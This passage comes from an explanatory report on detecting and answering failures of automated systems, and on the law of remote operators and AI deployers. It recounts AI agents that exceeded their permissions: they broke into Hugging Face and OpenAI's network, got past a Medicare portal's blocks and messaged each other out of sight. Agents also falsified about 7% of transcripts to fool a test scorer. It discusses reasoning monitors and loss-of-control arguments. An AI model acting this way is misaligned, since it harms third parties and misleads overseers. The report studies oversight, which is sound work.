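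OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the break-in to Saturday 11 July. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when the agents were still preparing. By Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion and published a notice, but did not know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI saw the notice and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert went off about agents' activity on OpenAI's network, but nobody yet had reason to connect it with Hugging Face. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials and had also found one of OpenAI's server addresses in its own investigation.

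OpenAI's monitoring therefore detected the attack on Hugging Face only indirectly, by catching something else that led back to it. Sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also say that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. The delay harmed OpenAI too, because between 13 and 19 July the agents got into its internal network and gained full control of a research cluster.

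There had been several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared service. They took it offline and closed the weaknesses they had found.
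- On 7 July, the tests resumed. By the next day agents were back on the internet.

The leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the agents' messages, which another team at the company had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as OpenAI missing warning signs and failing to act on them. "Failing to act" seems the better description of 27 June, when people looked, correctly identified the source, and made the wrong decision. That mistake was probably easier to make because the agents were taking a hacking test, in which some hacking is normal.

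Most of this account of the delay comes from OpenAI. It is fairly believable because the company admits embarrassing things in it, but the outside investigators didn't check it. They had six days on the premises, and examining OpenAI's own investigation wasn't part of their assignment.

The attack also seems to have faded partly by itself before OpenAI knew about it. Wijk and colleagues report that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified. That and a lack of useful results led to a sharp drop in activity.

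After OpenAI found out, it took at least ten days to stop everything. It began shutting down the hacking tests on 19 July and reported that all work with that family of models had stopped by 23 July. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

The longest delay with known dates began three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine in an internal test. A statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent got in anyway.

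Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 55 days after the access. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. The agency's security staff saw the email the following afternoon.

The 55 days could easily have been longer, because OpenAI might not have looked without the attack on Hugging Face. It found the incident during a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after that attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

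OpenAI attributed the next 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. Services Australia, the agency concerned, has often taken longer to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. It reported 71% of them 50 days or more after learning of the breach.

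The agency's part of the delay was short but avoidable. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI had written to a public mailbox that attracted hoaxes and that, according to a minister, staff checked once a day. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, so a daily check should have found it that day, but nobody saw it until 2:12 p.m. on Friday. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, a public page for people who spot weaknesses, tells them not to use it for reporting cyber-attacks. It is unclear whether OpenAI used that page's address, but someone reporting a weakness that an AI agent had already exploited might not know where to send the report.

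Unlike the shop's agent, the Medicare agent did not keep doing harm throughout the delay. It appears to have been in the portal early on a single morning, Australian time. But the agency did not know about the weakness for 85 days, and anyone else could have found and used it in that time.

Less is known about Anthropic's case. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Disclosure came three to four months after the earliest of these tests, but the delay in noticing could be much shorter, because Anthropic may have known about the breaches for some time before disclosing them.

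A misconfigured test is presumably hard to notice, because the people running it believe it is set up safely and have no reason to look for victims. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had no such excuse for leaving it running for six days after its attack, because the attack was on a public blog that the operator had asked for.

### What shortens the delay

Each of these organisations had records of what its system was doing, but nobody was reading them. Knight had 97 emails, and OpenAI had the Medicare agent's run on file for weeks before anyone looked at it. The first wrong date appears in the shop's log within a minute of the supplier's change.

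Logs are more useful after harm is discovered, for working out what happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days. The commercial models the company tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it had to switch to a freely available model on its own computers. A company would do well to check before an emergency whether the models it plans to use will process such data.

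The log also has to be stored where the system can't change it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, but the falsifications could also mislead a human investigator reading the same transcripts.

Someone has to receive the warning and be responsible for answering it. Knight's emails went to a group, and nobody in the group had the job of reading them. After the July attack, which ran over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

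But OpenAI's alert of 27 June did reach responders, and they let the test continue. Its new rule changes what happens when they are unsure. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Suppose a pause costs $C$, letting a real incident continue costs $H$, and a fraction $q$ of alerts are real. Pausing is worthwhile when

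$$qH > C.$$

If one alert in 100 is real, pausing at every alert is worthwhile only if an incident would do more than 100 times as much harm as a pause. Delaying a test by a few hours does so little harm that OpenAI's staff should nearly always pause. The 30 minutes would have been far too long for Knight, which would have lost about $300 million in that time. OpenAI is also working on software to end a test if the people it pages don't respond, which would make the arrangement more like the vigilance device on a train.

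Where half an hour is too long, both the monitoring and the response have to be automatic. The SEC suggests that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A program doing that would have found millions of orders coming out for 212 going in, and could have stopped the router within seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

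Monitoring AI agents is harder because it isn't obvious what to count. OpenAI uses other models to read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and look for signs of trouble. Before July, these monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding, but not the hacking tests. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

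That is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour, so it is much less certain how well they would detect an unfamiliar problem. OpenAI also does not give their false alarm rate.

Outsiders can notice what the operator's own monitoring misses. Hugging Face, the target of the attack, knew about it days before OpenAI did but didn't know whom to tell. Its investigation turned up a server address that OpenAI would have recognised immediately. If the two companies had compared notes in detail on 17 July, OpenAI might have found the connection three days earlier, perhaps before the agents took over its research cluster.

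In the Medicare case, a better channel would have saved much less time. If the agency had read OpenAI's email within the hour, the delay would have fallen from 85 days to about 84. A direct phone call to the right official might have prevented some confusion, and the prime minister's office wouldn't have waited nine days to hear of it. Only OpenAI could have shortened the delay substantially, by searching its records sooner and spending less than a month confirming what it found.

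A review after the event, which is a kind of audit, uncovered those records. Audits are slow. Even a quarterly audit that caught everything would take about six weeks to find a typical incident, hardly less time than OpenAI took to find this one. Audits can still find problems that nobody has thought to set an alert for, if the auditors ask the right questions. Knight's compliance staff listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

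A company can also learn too little from an earlier failure. In October 2011, Knight mistakenly left test data in a live trading system and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't check more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders. OpenAI did something similar in early July 2026, when it closed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests two days after the alert. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents, including whether training encouraged the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it would do more to prevent the next incident than to shorten the current one.

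### From these incidents to catastrophe

None of these incidents was a catastrophe in the sense of killing many people or doing damage that a society can't repair. Some people think they show how one could happen. OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models present the possibility of losing control. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Automated systems can do damage much faster than people can diagnose it, as at Knight.
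2. Many copies can act together. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, so 700 of them achieved things that one probably couldn't have.
3. Some damage can't be undone.
4. The people responsible have taken days or weeks to notice a break-in by their own agents.
5. So a system with more power and access could do something terrible and permanent before anyone stopped it.

The incidents are good evidence for the points about speed, copies and slow detection, but weaker evidence about irreversible damage. Data theft can't be undone, but the data stolen here was not very important. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the customer content the agents accessed consisted of five datasets, apparently related to the tests they were taking. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public, and it replaced the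 stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Fortune reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare incident "relatively minor".

Knight's loss was huge for the firm, but other traders gained much of it. The SEC notes that the faulty orders gave some market participants worse prices and others better ones.

The limited damage isn't entirely reassuring, because it seems to be due more to the agents' goals than to anyone's supervision. They had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems for a while and focused mostly on how a test was scored. Agents with the same access and a destructive goal could presumably have done much worse. Still, a few agents refused to take part and some objected to particular tactics, so it would be wrong to assume that they would have done anything to achieve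 their goals.

Schneier compares the attack with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a student released in 1988 and that spread further than he intended. The comparison is useful to both sides, because the worm disrupted thousands of computers when every copy had the same flaw, but administrators then repaired the damage and carried on.

A better objection to the argument is that large harms tend to be easy to notice. Knight's staff saw the problem almost at once because the positions were so big, whereas nobody noticed the agent in the Medicare portal because it did so little. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but there is an obvious reason to expect one. If the agents had deleted every model on Hugging Face, thousands of users would have complained within minutes. The 55 days in the Medicare case and the $10 million a minute at Knight therefore don't show that a system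 could do $10 million of damage a minute for 55 days.

A catastrophe would have to avoid early detection in some other way. It could be over very quickly, or the system could spend weeks on something hard to notice, such as collecting credentials, and cause visible harm only at the end. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for the second possibility, since the warning signs began in May and the break-in came in July.

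Faster detection may not help much if the damage is quick. If an agent can delete all of a company's records and backups in 20 minutes, noticing after an hour instead of nine days won't save any of them. Limiting which records and backups the agent can access would protect the rest.

This also affects how much inattention is to blame. OpenAI's on-call staff examined the agents' activity on 27 June and misjudged it, and Knight's senior staff watched the losses build up. An attentive person in either job could have made the same mistakes. But more attention would probably have prevented most of the harm in the cases of the unread emails at Knight and the reasoning monitors that OpenAI had but didn't run on its hacking tests. The catastrophe argument is strongest for systems that can do irreversible damage in minutes, and a more attentive operator would make the least difference with those systems.

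## Legal duties of remote operators and who is liable

Legislators can require a company to employ a qualified supervisor and decide who pays when a system does harm while nobody is watching, but they can't make anyone pay attention. The rules are most detailed for cars and least detailed for AI agents.

### Who has to be watching

Germany has separate rules for people who advise a car and people who drive it remotely. The law firm Luther explains that a 2021 change to the country's Road Traffic Act allowed driverless cars in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can intervene in an emergency. The supervisor's job is close to remote assistance. According to Rödl's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, a consultancy's account of the planned law, the supervisor can approve or specify manoeuvres and deactivate the car, but the car does all the steering.

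A remote operator doesn't have to watch the car continuously. Under the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 430/21* (2021), she must assess an alternative manoeuvre and release the car to carry it out once the car alerts her. Her main duty therefore begins only if the car detects that it needs help. The car's keeper, the person or company that runs it, must make sure that she fulfils her duties.

Keepers must also give each car a full inspection every 90 days. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, calls the fixed interval disproportionate because the cars continuously diagnose themselves. That is reasonable for faults the car can detect, such as a worn brake pad with a sensor on it, but inspections are most useful for faults it can't detect. Even for those, inspection is slow, since a fault will last 45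 days on average before the next one.

A remote driver has stricter duties under the transport ministry ordinance *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), which took effect in December 2025. She is legally the vehicle's driver for as long as she controls it or has a duty to control it, even if she walks away while it is moving. She must be at least 21, work for the keeper, and have held a licence for three years. Her training must cover signal delay, video faults and the sickness some people get from watching a moving picture while sitting still.

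German law lets a driver using an approved automated system turn away from the road under certain conditions, but she must stay ready to take over. With ordinary driver assistance, looking away can still count as negligence, according to a Deutscher Bundestag document. The permission has had little practical effect. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW both got approval for such systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand.

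Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. A company therefore can't get a weak system through the legal test by promising that somebody will watch it closely. Cars with nobody in charge on board will need a licensed operator. Much of the detail depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

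Remote driving falls outside that definition. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, found in 2023 that existing law didn't clearly forbid it. The Commission recommended banning remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless a safety driver is in the vehicle or the company has special permission. It also recommended eventually creating a licensing system, and not holding remote drivers liable for things beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

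California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the duties of both to commercial services.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years | Valid licence |
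| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Certified for each driving task | Certified for each type of request |
| Must be able to stop the vehicle | Yes | Yes |

The stricter requirements apply to the person who steers. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a question about a school bus, and the car drove past children who were boarding. In California, that assistant would have needed only a licence and training. Koopman's view that legal duties should depend on who has the power to cause harm seems stronger here than it did in the discussion of definitions.

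The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, points out that a remote driver of a heavy truck may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, while a remote driver of a robotaxi has no such limit. The robotaxi company must describe how it will reduce fatigue, but it can choose the shift length.

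### How many systems one person may run

Drones have the clearest limit on how many machines one person may operate. Part 107 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules, which covers most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, prohibits anyone from piloting more than one at a time. The FAA can waive this, and has done so for light shows in which one pilot is responsible for hundreds of drones. Light shows are an easy case because the drones fly a rehearsed route and the organisers can keep the public out of the area below.

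In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would move most of the responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would monitor flights and step in when necessary. Under the simpler of two kinds of approval, a company could have up to 100 active delivery drones, or 25 for surveying. These limits apply to the company's fleet, so they don't directly limit how many drones one coordinator can monitor. An executive order had called for a final rule by early February 2026, and a final rule may differ from the proposal.

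The California DMV requires each company to describe how it assigns requests for assistance and decides how many remote staff it needs on duty, but the state sets no ratio of cars to remote staff. Germany's remote-driving ordinance similarly requires a "sufficient" number of drivers.

There is a good case against a fixed legal limit on the number of cars per remote assistant. The fan-out formula gives a different answer for every system and kind of road, so a limit of, say, 20 would be too strict for a good fleet in easy traffic and too loose for a bad one. It would also become outdated with each software update. But a company that works out its own staffing may assume that its cars will need help independently of one another. During the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo cars needed help at once.

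A limit on response time avoids much of this difficulty, because companies must meet it even on bad days. Since 1 July 2026, companies in California have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. The California State Assembly paper illustrates the need for this rule with the power cut, during which Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes.

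Emergency officials can also order cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Such an order could have cleared some of the blocked junctions if the cars could still move. The 30-second limit applies to officials' calls but not to requests from the cars themselves, so a company could meet it while hundreds of cars wait for an assistant.

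### Where the operator may sit and what companies must disclose

Germany requires remote drivers and their equipment to be in the country. The Law Commission recommended that the UK prohibit remote driving from abroad until suitable international agreements exist. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has told a state Assembly committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so a remote operator there can work from another country.

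The main argument for keeping operators nearby is that it makes the law easier to enforce. Police can't easily test an operator on another continent for alcohol, and a court may struggle to make that operator appear. Koopman wants states to specify where operators must be, for example in the same state as the vehicles, and to make companies keep records of who handled each interaction. A location rule would probably do much less to prevent mistakes. Distance adds some signal delay, but for a remote assistant the delay matters less than her training and the picture she sees. The assistant who got the school bus wrong was in the United States, in Michigan.

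Companies have been reluctant to publish how much help their cars need. After Senator Markey's inquiry, Futurism reported that Tesla's remote staff work in Austin and Palo Alto. Tesla refused to disclose how often those staff take over, saying the figure would reveal trade secrets. Missy Cummings suggested that Tesla was withholding it because frequent interventions would show how far the cars are from autonomy. Either explanation could be true. A senator's letter doesn't legally oblige a company to answer.

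California's new safety reports will help regulators more than the public. A company must describe when its cars signal for help, how quickly staff respond, what staff can see, and the average and maximum signal delay. It must also report each "immobilization", including how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

According to the California State Assembly paper, an immobilization is a car stopped in a traffic lane that someone has to retrieve or drive, either on the spot or remotely. This seems to exclude a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes until an assistant's advice gets it going again. Many of Waymo's 1,593 stops may have been of that kind, which is the kind that would reveal a shortage of assistants.

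Texas, which for years let companies run driverless cars without a state permit, has also become stricter. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that new rules would require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, after robotaxis blocked first responders. With licensing, the state could revoke a company's permission to operate.

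A working group of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, or captain, who might not need to be on board but should be able to intervene when necessary. As of 2025, the IMO planned to have a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 2032. A master ashore creates an unusual jurisdiction problem, since the ship could fly one country's flag, sail in another's waters and be commanded from a third.

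### AI systems and the people who run them

The European Union's AI Act has general rules on human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain safety components of regulated products. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it, override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 covers the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under its own authority. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

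Neither article sets a maximum number of systems per person or a deadline for noticing a fault. An employer could appoint a trained supervisor with a working stop button and still give her far too much to watch. This might breach the duty of effective oversight, but a regulator would have to argue that without a numerical limit to cite.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported.

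They will also not cover most of the agents discussed so far. The shop owner is a deployer because she uses her agent for business, but telling customers when a parcel will arrive is almost certainly not high-risk. The Act also exempts people from a deployer's duties when their use is purely personal and non-professional, such as running an agent as a hobby. If MJ Rathbun's operator was a hobbyist in Europe, the Act would not have required the operator to read the agent's posts, keep its logs or be able to stop it.

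Under the EU AI Act, developers that sell an AI model in the EU must document it, and those that make the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. The Act exempts many free, open-source systems unless they fall into one of its regulated categories. These rules don't make anyone responsible for checking on a particular agent left running at home. That leaves the laws on negligence, defamation and computer misuse, which generally apply only after harm has occurred.

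### Who pays

Under German law, the keeper of a car is strictly liable for accidents, which means the keeper has to pay even without being at fault. This also applies to driverless cars, so the victim doesn't need to find out whether the technical supervisor was inattentive. When such a car is driving itself, the keeper's liability is limited to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage, twice the usual amounts.

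A remote driver can be liable as well. The law firm CMS explains in its guide *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* that the company running the remote-driving system counts as the keeper, while the remote driver has the same liability as a driver in the car. The law presumes that the driver was at fault, so she is liable unless she proves otherwise. In practice, compulsory insurance should pay most claims.

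The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages consider this system one of the most modern of its kind because it leaves no gap in protection for victims. They think the main difficulty is deciding how insurers and manufacturers should divide the cost afterwards. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, also observed that a private owner of a driverless car could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties, which seem designed for commercial fleets.

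The UK reaches a similar result through insurance. Under a 2018 law, when a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

American victims more often have to prove that someone was careless or that a product was defective. If a remote assistant carelessly causes harm in the course of her work, her employer usually has to pay for it, though the company running the service may argue that an independent contractor employed her. Proving that driving software was defective can require expensive experts, which is hard to justify for minor damage such as a dented door. Before starting a commercial service in California, a company has to show that it can pay damages.

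A careless absence can be negligent in itself. In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. The man in charge of it had been ashore for about 21 hours, and if he had been aboard he could have called for help with the leak. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* gave a famous test for such cases. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

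$$B < PL.$$

Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear part of the loss.

The test also works for the shop owner. As before, her agent develops a fault once in 30 days and sends one wrong message a minute until she checks, and each check is as much trouble as ten wrong messages. If she checked every two days, faults would cause an average of 48 wrong messages a day. Checking every 8 hours would prevent 40 of those, and the extra checks would be only as much trouble as 25, so checking every two days would be negligent. Checking every 4 hours instead of every 8 would prevent only four more, for extra trouble equal to 30. On these numbers, she can leave the agent alone for a working day without being careless. A judge would rarely have such exact figures, but the comparison explains why the law doesn't require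 constant attention.

She couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. Air Canada tried this in a case that a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided in 2024. Its website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few of them would probably accept the airline's argument.

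The EU has made it easier to claim against developers. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and some lost data, but not purely financial losses or damage to reputation. It would therefore not help a customer who lost a day's pay waiting for a parcel, or Scott Shambaugh after MJ Rathbun's post. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

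Sometimes the victim can't find anyone to hold liable. Shambaugh could have had a good defamation claim and still not known whom to sue, because MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous. He might have asked a court to order the hosting companies to identify the account holder, but that costs money and may produce only a false name.

That also weakens the incentive to pay attention beforehand. If an operator expects to pay for only a fraction $q$ of the harm, the checking interval that is cheapest for her becomes

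$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda r q}}.$$

If the shop owner expected to pay for all the harm, her best interval would be about 15 and a half hours. If she expected to pay for a quarter of it, her best interval would be 31 hours, and at one hundredth it would be more than six days. Registering agents that can contact strangers would raise $q$ by making their operators easier to find, but it would burden careful hobbyists, and a dishonest operator could choose not to register.

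Traffic offences raise a different problem because police have nobody in the car to ticket. Officers in California can now send the company a notice of noncompliance. Inside Global Tech gives the starting date as 1 July 2026, while the California State Assembly paper gives 1 January. The Assembly paper also says that a notice carries no specific penalty. However, the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

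### The operator as a moral crumple zone

A law that holds the operator responsible may punish someone who could have done very little to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator takes the blame for an automated system that she only partly controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on their errors than on how automation had shaped the task they suddenly faced.

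The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this pattern in part. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was the only one convicted of a crime, although the company had switched off the factory braking system and rarely checked its camera footage. Uber reached a financial settlement with members of the victim's family.

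But she was partly to blame, because she had put a television show on her phone and an attentive operator would have had time to prevent the collision. The stronger complaint is that she was punished while the company faced no criminal penalty for its decisions. Punishing her is also easier to defend than punishing a remote assistant who has a few seconds to interpret an unfamiliar street.

Koopman thinks companies can also make the opposite mistake and leave nobody to blame. He imagines a new assistant in Central America, with one day of cursory training, who tells a robotaxi in Oklahoma to proceed. The robotaxi then kills a pedestrian. Oklahoma holds the car's computer responsible for traffic violations, and the assistant has been told that safety isn't his job, so Koopman concludes nobody would be responsible. His conclusion is convincing for traffic offences but seems too strong for compensation,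 since the family could still sue the company, at considerable expense.

Under one proposal, the manufacturer would be responsible for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged, even if a human assistant gave it bad advice. If the computer can't cope, it should hand all responsibility to a qualified human driver and keep the car safe during the transition. An advantage is that this puts the cost on the company that designs the software, writes the questions put to assistants and hires the staff. A possible drawback is that assistants would have less to lose from carelessness, though their employer could still retrain or dismiss them.

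### Do human-oversight rules work?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policies are worse than ineffective, because an agency can defend its use of a flawed algorithm by citing the official who reviews the output, then blame that official when the algorithm goes wrong. Green proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

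Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use with greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. They distinguish a control loop, in which a person receives information and sends back instructions, from the everyday sense of keeping a colleague in the loop, which implies that she will know what is happening but probably won't do anything. A company can use the phrase to promise human control when it only keeps someone informed.

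They accept that the operator of a remote robot can be in a real control loop, and they mainly criticize software that makes decisions about people. Their criticism still applies to a robot operator who could send instructions but never does. They advise asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, with losses mainly in decision tasks. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the person and raised it when the AI wasn't. If that holds generally, adding a human reviewer could become less useful as systems improve. However, this is a demanding comparison, because a combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than an unaided person. A supervisor may also be there to deal with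 one rare disaster, not just to improve average accuracy.

Wilson and colleagues also worry that organisations could avoid some protections in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by adding a nominal human reviewer, because those protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The incentive is real, but the loophole is narrower than it sounds. European regulators reject token human involvement in their guidance, and the UK's regulator requires human input to be meaningful. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Proof is the harder problem, because a rejected applicant can't see how long the reviewer spent on her case.

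The best reply to these critics is that people behave differently when they know they'll have to answer for the result. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. The setting was artificial, but the experiment directly tested how people use automation. At Knight, making one person answerable for reading the warning emails would have been an easy improvement.

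However, being responsible didn't keep the Tempe operator's eyes on the road, and the threat of dismissal didn't stop 18 of her colleagues from using their phones. A named supervisor also can't do much if she has 50 systems to watch or a stop button that doesn't work. A regulator could require a company to name a supervisor and also provide the evidence Green demands, by planting harmless faults in her work and reporting how many she catches and how long she takes. California and the EU both require training, which is easier to document, but training certificates don't show whether supervisors would notice a fault.
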